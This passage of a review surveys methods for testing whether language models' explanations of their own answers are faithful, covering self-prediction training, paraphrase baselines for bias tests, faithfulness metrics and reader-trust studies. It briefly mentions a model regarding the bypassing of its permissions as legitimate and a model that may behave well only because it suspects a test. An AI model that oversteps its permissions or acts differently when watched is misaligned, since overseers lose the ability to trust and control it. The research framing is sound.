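None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools' outputs usually described the edited feature and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but rarely connected them. The ordinary-language descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

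The researchers acknowledge that the test is a stand-in for harder problems, since anyone able to run the model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect. The test covers only behaviour whose causes a prompt edit can isolate, and most of that behaviour is fairly simple. They also excluded tools that alter activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows what the best possible score is, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without trying the edit.

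### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They gave two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, their own past responses and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about edits, using about 40,000 examples for each model. On investigations left out of the training data, including some from a different source of prompts, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 on the scale used in the last table.

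The improvement carried over to planted cues, which the training had not targeted. The researchers asked each model whether removing a cue would change its answer. The scores below are Youden's J, the share of "yes" responses when removing the cue did change the answer minus the share when it did not. The last column gives Claude Opus 4.8's score from the same transcripts.

| Model | Cue | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
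|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a dispute | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint on an exam question | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a dispute | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint on an exam question | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost everything. The larger model rarely answered yes even after training, which kept its scores low. The exam results may overstate Opus's skill as a predictor, because a hint that made no difference was more likely to point to the right answer. A predictor that could answer the exam questions could therefore do well without any information about the model.

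When the researchers trained the models to write full explanations instead of predicting the effects of edits, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The explanations described specific edits in confident language but were often wrong about their effects.

### Prediction without a description of the process

An explanation may predict a model's answers well without describing how the model reached them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The substitute models had no access to the original model's workings, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any competent model might give.

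Mayne, Kang and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap and take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge on their task. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two models, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well.

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a printout of a model's weights, which no person could use to predict what the model would do.

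How much an accurate prediction reveals about causes depends on what the tester changes in the input. If older job applicants in a test always have more experience, an explanation that cites experience will correctly predict the choices of a model that actually goes by age. The tester has to vary age and experience separately to find the mistake. CHIVE found an example when Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

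Many users only need to predict what the model would do. A clinician deciding whether to rely on a model's risk rating for the next patient needs to know which differences between patients would change the rating, and a correct account of how the model calculated it might not tell them. Even claims about what a model was thinking often matter because of what they predict. In their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them if it had thought doing so was not legitimate.

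That defence is weaker when nobody can run the edited case. For example, to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, researchers would need a version of the scenario that the model believed was real, and they may not be able to write one.

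## Telling a real effect from general sensitivity to wording

Many language models change some of their answers after any edit to the input, even one that only swaps a word for a synonym. A changed answer is therefore not enough to show that the edit's target, such as a patient's gender or a planted cue, had an effect of its own. To establish that, a tester needs to know how often the answers would have changed anyway.

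### Why an edit to text is never a pure intervention

Replacing "she" with "he" in a medical case changes both a fact and the text's word associations, and a language model may react to either. The same is true of changing "frosty" to "mild" in the greenhouse story.

There are also many ways to make the same change. One tester might replace the pronouns, and another might add the sentence "The patient is male." If the model responds differently to the two versions, "the effect of gender on the answer" has no single value. Epidemiologists use the term "treatment variation irrelevance" for the assumption that the version makes no difference. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes it as the assumption that an exposure has the same effect on a person however that person came to be exposed.

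The assumption often fails in medicine too. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. After starting, some mothers stop within three months, others carry on, and some use a bottle. The effect on a baby's weight depends on which of these the mother does.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl objects to confusing a condition with the means of bringing it about. On his view, a temperature has its own effects, and the method used to set it may have side effects. When a tester edits a text to change a patient's gender, the gender is the condition and the wording is the means. A language model receives only the wording, so the tester can't remove the side effects, but can estimate their size with a second edit that changes the wording and leaves the gender the same.

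### Swapping gender and paraphrasing

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, made both edits to 919 medical exam questions, each about a patient and with four possible answers. They had removed the questions in which gender mattered clinically. In one version they swapped every gendered word. In the other, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one sentence of the original. Two models derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered all the versions:

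| Model size | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% (about 137) | 14.1% (about 130) |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% (about 68) | 6.0% (about 55) |

The gender edit changed 137 answers and the paraphrase changed about 130, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase for comparison, the 137 changes would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias. The larger model changed fewer answers after either edit, but it had a detectable gender effect, with about 13 more answers changed by the gender edit than by the paraphrase (p = 0.04).

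The comparison with paraphrases undermines the claim that the small model treats gender as a reason, but it does not make the model safe to use. The model still gave a different answer in about one case in seven when only the patient's gender changed.

A baseline edit has to alter as much text as the targeted edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) they paraphrased in a set of patient descriptions from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore made each paraphrase change as many tokens as its targeted edit. In one description, the gender swap altered one of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also altered one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

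### The paired test

Like the older word-insertion test, a flip rate misses shifts in probability that leave the model's first choice the same, such as a fall in "yes" from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

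JSD = ½ Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂ [Q(y) / M(y)]

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

Each question then has two divergences, one for the targeted edit and one for the paraphrase, and the test asks whether the first is larger on average. Here is an invented example with five questions:

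| Question | After gender swap | After paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.027. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.012, so the average difference is about 2.45 standard errors above zero. If the gender swap had no extra effect, a result this high would occur about 3.5% of the time.

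Pairing the results by question and subtracting removes variation between questions, such as question 2 being sensitive to both edits and question 3 to neither. If the test treated the two columns as separate groups, the same difference would be only 0.55 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about model comparisons, where pairing answers to the same question can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

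Yang and colleagues also ran simulations where they set the true effect. The divergence reliably detected moderate effects, but the flip rate detected them hardly more often than it produced false positives.

### Which effects survive the baseline

In 2025 Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues reported that gender and writing style influenced language models' medical advice more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with paraphrases for comparison. Using 100 patient descriptions, they ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three yes-or-no questions (such as whether the patient could manage at home), four edits, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models. After correction for the number of tests, five were significant, all involving the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language, such as exclamations and "really". Neither swapping nor removing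 the patient's gender had a detectable effect.

With only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed small effects. The five positive results are also slightly doubtful, because some of the colourful rewrites were so extensive that GPT-5.2 could not produce an equally extensive paraphrase. But the method does detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model's flip rate was 84 percentage points above the baseline.

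A gender effect also remained in a test on biographies of professors and nurses, where the model had to name each person's profession. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so this shift would lower a probability of 50% to about 38%. The model was usually far more certain than 50%, and the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, so a tester who looked only at flips might have called the model unbiased.

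The bias was easy to detect because the researchers measured its direction as well as its size. Most of their other tests measure only size, so they can miss a real effect. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in half the cases and lowers it by 1 in the rest, while changing an applicant's race raises it by 1 every time. Both edits shift the log-odds by the same amount, so the paired test may find no difference between them, even though race has a consistent effect.

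In DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, describing someone as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. No demographic change passed the test against paraphrases, but the test compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions, so the model may still have consistently favoured one group. Comparing the average signed shift after each edit would show whether it did.

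### Using the baseline for explanations

All of these experiments measured answers, not explanations. To apply the same baseline to explanations, a tester could prepare three versions of the greenhouse story: the original, one with a brown coat instead of a green one, and one with a single word elsewhere replaced by a synonym. Next-word probabilities aren't useful for open-ended text, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the tester would compare how often each set of causal arrows appears over many runs.

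Suppose the full explanation appears in 80 of 100 runs with the original story, 71 after a word is replaced with a synonym, and 70 after the coat's colour is changed. The model's explanations may be somewhat unstable, but nothing suggests that the coat's colour affects them. If the explanation had appeared in 79 runs after the synonym edit, and the same gap between the two edits appeared across many stories, the coat's colour would be a likely cause. The synonym baseline matters less when an edit changes a real cause, because a model that is merely unstable will seldom give the one correct new explanation.

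The word-insertion tests described earlier penalize a self-explanation for omitting an inserted word that changed the answer. But if replacing a word elsewhere with a synonym would have changed the answer just as often, the inserted word may not have been a reason for the answer. Testers should therefore look for omissions only among cues whose effects exceed this baseline.

### Models that answer at random

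Some answers change without any edit, because language models usually generate each word partly at random. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, two separate runs will give different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

Rerunning the unchanged prompt measures random variation in the model's answers, but it cannot replace comparison with a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues took ten samples of every prompt in the medical advice study. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed effects larger than random variation, but 12 of those were not distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop from 14 to 2.

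The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the effect. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a change in how often one explanation appears, at the usual 5% threshold:

| Change in rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| From 25% to 75% | About 15 |
| From 40% to 60% | About 97 |
| From 45% to 55% | About 390 |

These figures apply to a single story. If we want to generalize to other stories, the choice of stories adds noise that extra runs cannot remove. Suppose an edit's true effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the explanation appears about half the time. With 100 stories and 10 runs of each version, the standard error of the average effect is 3.0 points. Running each version 100 times instead reduces it to 2.1 points, while using 1,000 stories with the original 10 runs reduces it to 0.9.

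Using the same random numbers for both runs can also reduce how many runs are needed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that this can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models reliably.

Randomness also makes it unclear what a model "would have said". GPT-3.5 chose the 26-year-old nurse 74% of the time when the nurse was a woman and 30% of the time when the genders were swapped. We can't tell from these rates whether, in a particular run where it chose the 26-year-old woman, it would still have chosen the 26-year-old if the genders had been swapped.

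Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the tester should simply run the model on the changed prompt. If the model gave answer y to prompt x, the chance that it would have given answer y* to a different prompt x* is

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

The original answer drops out of the right-hand side. In the nursing case the chance is 30%, whatever GPT-3.5 said the first time.

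Other researchers hold the random draw fixed in a way that keeps the imagined answer close to the real one. Beckers shows that this approach and the simple view can give very different results. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely under either prompt, and it picked 1. If the draw is held fixed in this way, the model would certainly have picked 1 under the other prompt too, whereas on the simple view the chance of that is one in a thousand.

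Beckers objects to taking the actual random draw literally, because that makes the answer depend on accidents of the software. If the program takes its random numbers from the clock, what the model would have said to another prompt could depend on what day it was. He accepts that favouring answers close to the original is useful for some purposes, but it suits explanation badly, because someone looking for edits that change an answer would find fewer of them.

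The simple view requires only repeated runs, and it works when there are few possible outputs. Explanations can take endless forms, but the sets of causal arrows extracted from them are usually few enough to count.

### How strong an edit is

Two edits can alter the same amount of text but differ greatly in how much they should affect a model's answer. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) discusses a question about bacon left too long on a hot stove. Changing "bacon is a type of meat" to "bacon is a type of vegetable" in the model's written reasoning greatly changes the meaning, but the bacon would still burn, so a model that keeps its answer has not necessarily ignored its reasoning.

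Edits are rated for strength from 0, which does not interfere with the reasoning, to 3, which clearly shifts support to another answer on the list. Gemini 3 Flash and a human annotator followed the same criteria, and their ratings had a correlation of about 0.89. A standard numerical measure of how far two texts differ in meaning had almost no correlation with the ratings (between −0.10 and −0.06).

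Le and colleagues then rated edits from a 2025 study by Martin Tutek and colleagues, who had inserted a mistake into one reasoning step at a time to see whether the answer changed. They gave more than half of the edits a strength of 0 or 1. An unchanged answer after such a weak edit is poor evidence that the model doesn't use its reasoning.

The summary score for each model is its flip rate at strength 3 minus its flip rate at strength 0. On one set of science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 68.5 points for edits to the question and 24.7 for edits to its reasoning. All four models tested were small, and they often changed their answers after edits to the question that should have made no difference. One question compared a litre of feathers with a litre of iron nails, and the edit increased the nails to two litres. The feathers were still lighter, but the model switched its answer to heavier.

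The score has the same form as S + C − 1, but it counts any change of answer at strength 3 as a success. Since an edit of that strength points to a particular answer, a stricter version could require the model to choose that answer. The middle of the scale is also unreliable, because two annotators rating edits to reasoning agreed only slightly better than chance on strengths 1 and 2.

The ratings could also improve the baseline. Yang and colleagues concede that some of their paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too high and hide real effects. A tester could keep only the paraphrases that have a strength of 0 and alter as much text as the targeted edit.

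### Checking the measures of faithfulness

Even with a good baseline, a faithfulness score is only as reliable as the metric used to compute it. Checking a metric requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) obtain them in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing what a model treats as true.

For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they give one copy of the model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer and an unfaithful one of the second's. A measure's causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

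D = (number of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

F is the measure's score, and choosing at random gives 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. The averages below cover all eight combinations of model and task.

| Measure | What it checks | Lowest | Highest | Average |
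|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the reasoning | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrasing | Whether the answer survives a rewording of the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | Whether errors in the reasoning change the answer | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
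| Filler tokens | Whether replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Early answering | Whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps someone predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Inserted words | Whether the explanation mentions a word that changed the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No measure was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest. Its scores were significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight combinations but never exceeded 0.61. On multi-step questions, no measure was significantly better than chance.

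The bottom two rows look worse than they are because those measures give only a few possible scores, so most pairs tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A measure that gave every explanation the same score would get 0, although it is no worse than guessing. If ties counted as half, both rows would be close to 0.5. Ties also exaggerate the benefit of finer scoring. For Qwen on the fact-checking task, the measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.82 when it recorded how far the probabilities moved.

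The design also puts simulatability at a disadvantage. Both explanations of the Rihanna answer imply "no", so they help a reader predict it equally well. A follow-up question such as "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" would distinguish between them, and the simulatability tests in the previous section relied on changed questions like this.

The known reasons are only as reliable as the edits to the model. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogies, which required the model to treat false capitals of well-known countries as correct. CC-SHAP's most extreme scores, from 0.32 to 0.94, all come from the analogies, so they may mean little.

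In a later study, *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) avoided editing the model. They built tasks whose outputs show which intermediate steps the model must have carried out, then labelled 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or unfaithful. Most measures again performed close to chance. The best scored a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time, but did less well in other settings.

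A measure can even be systematically wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one measure with human labels and found that the corresponding figure was only 35%. A likely reason is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again after a step is removed. The measure then scores the step as having no effect because the answer didn't change.

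*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so even these "known" labels depend on the task and the intervention that produced them. It recommends finding out what each measure captures and where it fails, instead of searching for a universal score. Before using a measure on a new task, a tester could plant reasons in two copies of the model, confirm that the edits worked, and check which explanation the measure scores higher, counting ties as half.

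## Comparing and judging fluent explanations

To count how often a language model gives a particular explanation, a tester has to recognise it when it is worded differently. Models rarely repeat themselves exactly, and one small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### When two explanations are the same

Here are three explanations of what happened in the greenhouse:

- A: The plants died because the heater stopped.
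- B: Without heating, the orchids perished.
- C: The plants died, but not because the heater stopped.

A and B give the same cause, and C rejects it, but word overlap rates A as more similar to C than to B. If every word counts, A and B score 0.10 and A and C score 0.75 on the word-overlap measure that Chen and colleagues used to compare questions. Many programs ignore common words, and if those include "the", "because", "but" and "not", the score falls to 0 for A and B and rises to 1 for A and C.

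Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, works better for A and B. Texts on similar subjects usually have similar embeddings, so the embedding of "orchids perished" is close to that of "plants died". But A and C are also about the same subject, so their embeddings are probably similar too. The simplest embeddings average one list of numbers per word, so "the fuse stopped the heater" and "the heater stopped the fuse" get the same embedding. Newer ones take word order into account, but a high similarity still doesn't show that two texts make the same causal claims.

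Extracting the causes avoids most of this, because A and B both give the arrow heater → plants. Extraction can fail on a sentence such as "The fuse blew, but the heater was on another circuit and stopped when its thermostat broke." A crude extractor will list the fuse as a cause because the sentence mentions it. In the study of open what-if questions described earlier, human auditors rejected roughly one in ten extracted links.

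A language model judge can usually handle negation and paraphrase, but fluent prose can mislead it. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an example in which two boys throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The statement "Pebbles are being thrown into a body of water by two boys" follows from this description. When prompted to defend the wrong label, "neutral", GPT-4 wrote that the statement was accurate but left out the boys' clothes and the path. This changes the question from whether the statement follows to whether it is complete. Explanations of this kind misled both people and language model judges.

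A judge's reliability also depends on its task. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied short descriptions of what activates particular features inside two language models. They reworded the descriptions and had the same judge score every version. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. When the judge was asked which passages would activate a feature, reliability was 0.82 for one model's features and 0.93 for the other's. When it was asked whether the right words in a passage were marked, reliability was 0.24 and 0.27, respectively. Two standard measures of textual similarity stayed high throughout, so they did not reveal that the scores were unstable.

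A tester can check a judge of event explanations in a similar way, although those descriptions do not explain events. Suppose the tester writes 50 pairs that differ only in wording and 50 in which one causal claim is reversed. If the judge accepts 48 of the rewordings and catches 35 of the reversals, its accuracy is 83%, but its Youden's J is only 0.96 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.66. It misses 30% of the reversals, which are the errors that matter most here.

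### Different causes, both true

Given the greenhouse story, a language model may produce "The plants died because the fuse blew" in one run and "The plants died because of the frost" in another. These explanations are compatible because both are true in the story's causal model, and the language model has only selected a different cause. "The frost killed them, and the blown fuse made no difference" contradicts the fuse explanation, because no single causal model can make both true.

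Suppose a tester changes the colour of the gardener's coat and gets these invented results from 100 runs of each version:

| Causes in the explanation | Green coat | Brown coat |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse only | 60 | 35 |
| Frost only | 25 | 50 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |
| One cause, with the other denied | 0 | 0 |

If a baseline edit has no such effect, the coat has changed which cause the model mentions, and strictly speaking the model fails the invariance condition. To find out how serious the failure is, the tester can start new conversations and ask for every cause that contributed to the deaths. If the fuse and the frost both appear in nearly every list, regardless of the coat, only the model's choice of which cause to mention has changed. If the fuse drops out of the lists when the coat is brown, the failure is more serious. The tester must also count wrong entries, because asking for a full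 list encourages a model to add the alarm light or the gardener.

The other remedy is to specify the contrast in the question, so that naming the wrong cause is an error. The answer to "Why did the plants die last night, when they survived an equally cold night before?" is the fuse or the heater. If the question is instead why they died last night when they had survived the night before with the heater off, the answer is the frost.

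Changing which reason an explanation gives can still do harm. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 could show bias by changing its reason to suit its choice, without saying anything false about the candidates.

### Explanations too vague to fail

The explanation "A combination of equipment and weather conditions determined what happened to the plants" is true whether the plants froze, the night was mild or the backup ran. A model that always gave this explanation would score perfectly on stability. If the marker accepted any explanation that wasn't false, the model would also score perfectly on responding to real causes.

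One way to catch this is to show the marker an explanation without its story and ask which of the three stories it came from. The marker can easily match the correct explanations, but can only guess with the vague one and will be right a third of the time.

An uncertain explanation can still be specific. If the tester has deleted the sentence connecting the heater to the fuse, "The story doesn't establish whether the heater was running" fits that version and none of the others. A long list of possibilities is closer to a vague answer. "It could have been the fuse, the frost, disease or neglect" always includes the true cause, but it doesn't help the reader find it.

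### Leaving a cause out and denying it

"The frost killed the plants" does not mention the fuse, perhaps because the fuse's role was already obvious from the story. A marker should therefore record each cause as stated, denied or not mentioned. The tester can ask the model directly whether the fuse contributed. A "no" is an error, but a "yes" is weak evidence because the question suggests it. The tester should also ask about the alarm light, to check whether the model answers "yes" regardless of the cause.

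People both omit and deny the causes of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Some of the denials may have been true, since about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-most pair by chance, but they cannot all have been true.

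Direct questions also produced false admissions. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the rate of the intended answer ("Tide" in this case) from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs, and instead gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". When asked about the pairs, around a third of the students said they had probably had an effect. But nobody reported an influence for some cues, and for at least one cue, more than twice as many students reported an influence as were actually affected.

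Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, not by observing the actual causes. In a third study, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who read it thought it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found a similar result with language models. When they replaced a model's self-explanations with another model's, the predictions got only slightly worse.

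*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested shoppers' knowledge of what caused their decision, when the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself. On this view, a shopper could report correctly that she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had affected the comparison. This may answer the study's challenge to introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what caused a model to rank one job applicant above another.

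### Convincing reasons for any outcome

When the night is mild and the plants live, a model can write the false explanation "The heater kept them warm" as fluently as the true one. Its skill with prose comes from training on text and does not depend on following the causes in this story, so a tester can't expect the writing to get worse when the explanation is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead found the problem by testing predictions, which became much less accurate when models had to justify an answer they had rejected.

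People can also give reasons for choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen picture and asked why. In three of the 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected picture instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that the reasons for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotionality or complexity.

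More recent experiments suggest that many people notice the swap and don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a version on a computer and later asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported (65.5%). The rate was 83% for colour photographs but only 29% for faces, which are closer to the original experiment and harder to remember. Participants' pupils widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. Because there was no card trick, the results may not fully apply to the 2005 study.

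Ten people in the photograph experiment reported no swaps while it was running. Eight of them said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen, and nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. The same ambiguity is likely when a tester replaces a language model's answer in a transcript and asks for reasons. The model may give reasons because it has not detected the change or because it was asked for them, but in either case they do not explain the original answer.

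### What explanations do to readers

When readers can't check an answer, a fluent explanation may affect whether they trust it without improving that decision. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles with one panel missing from a grid. Participants chose the right panel 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time when they saw an AI's answer. When an explanation was added, either in prose or as a heatmap, accuracy was similar, at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

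Their next experiment split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. Readers who saw a prose explanation rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time (about 13 of 80 chances). Readers who saw the AI's probabilities for each option did so 37.5% of the time (30 of 80).

The first version of the paper reported significant differences in error recovery between the groups, but the test statistic it gave for them was identical to the one for accuracy. In the revised version the differences are not significant (p = .055). Neither explanations nor probabilities improved accuracy significantly over the AI's answer alone. The differences in error recovery may be real, since an experiment with groups of 20 can miss a large effect, but this one doesn't establish that prose explanations make errors harder to catch than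 probabilities do.

The pattern reversed when 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| What readers saw | Recovery from AI errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 47.5% | 72.5% |

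The recovery figures also have a duplicated test statistic, so the difference in accuracy is the firmer result. Cohen and colleagues suggest that prose suits these questions because readers can compare an argument in words with a problem in words. The probabilities were also less useful here, because the model was often very confident when wrong. The two experiments used different models and different tasks, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered.

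The content of an explanation may matter as much as the task. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates answers to hard science and maths problems, half of them wrong. The last column below follows from their other figures:

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | About 54% |
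| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | About 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | About 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | About 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | About 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe the usual kinds of explanation as persuasive but not informative, though their results are more favorable than that. The full reasoning led readers to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy equalled that of readers given the two-sided arguments (60.4%). But each group had only 25 people, so each figure in the last column depends on about 100 judgments and has a standard error of at least five percentage points.

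Larger experiments have found that explanations increase people's reliance on AI more consistently than they improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o's explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .44), but readers followed its predictions more often, including the wrong ones. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made diagnoses with an AI's help. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

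Professional judgment doesn't seem to remove the effect. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 proposals for a global health competition, some with recommendations from GPT-4. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues found in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that adding reasons to the recommendations made the screeners follow them more often but did not improve their decisions.

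Explanations don't always make readers more confident. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty (p = .652).

### The claim that plausibility replaces evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, see a more fundamental problem than misplaced trust. They argue that a language model produces likely text without forming or testing beliefs, and that its readers feel they know something without having judged it. They call this condition "Epistemia". In their view, larger models will not fix it, and it persists even when every answer is accurate, because the harm comes from skipping the evaluation.

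Their paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment. It combines a claim about models with a claim about readers, and reader studies can test only the claim about readers. The studies of medical students and proposal screeners partly support that claim, but the LSAT result counts against its general form. Readers who accepted every answer would have scored 60%, while those given the language model's explanations scored 72.5%, so they must have rejected some wrong answers and worked out the right ones. They also did better than readers given only the answer. Fluent prose can help people evaluate an argument when they can check it against the question in front of them.

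The contrast with human judgment is also less sharp than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that people test their beliefs against evidence and other people's objections. But the shoppers in the stocking study explained their choices by what seemed plausible, and nothing in the situation corrected them. People also often substitute plausibility for evaluation when they explain their own choices.

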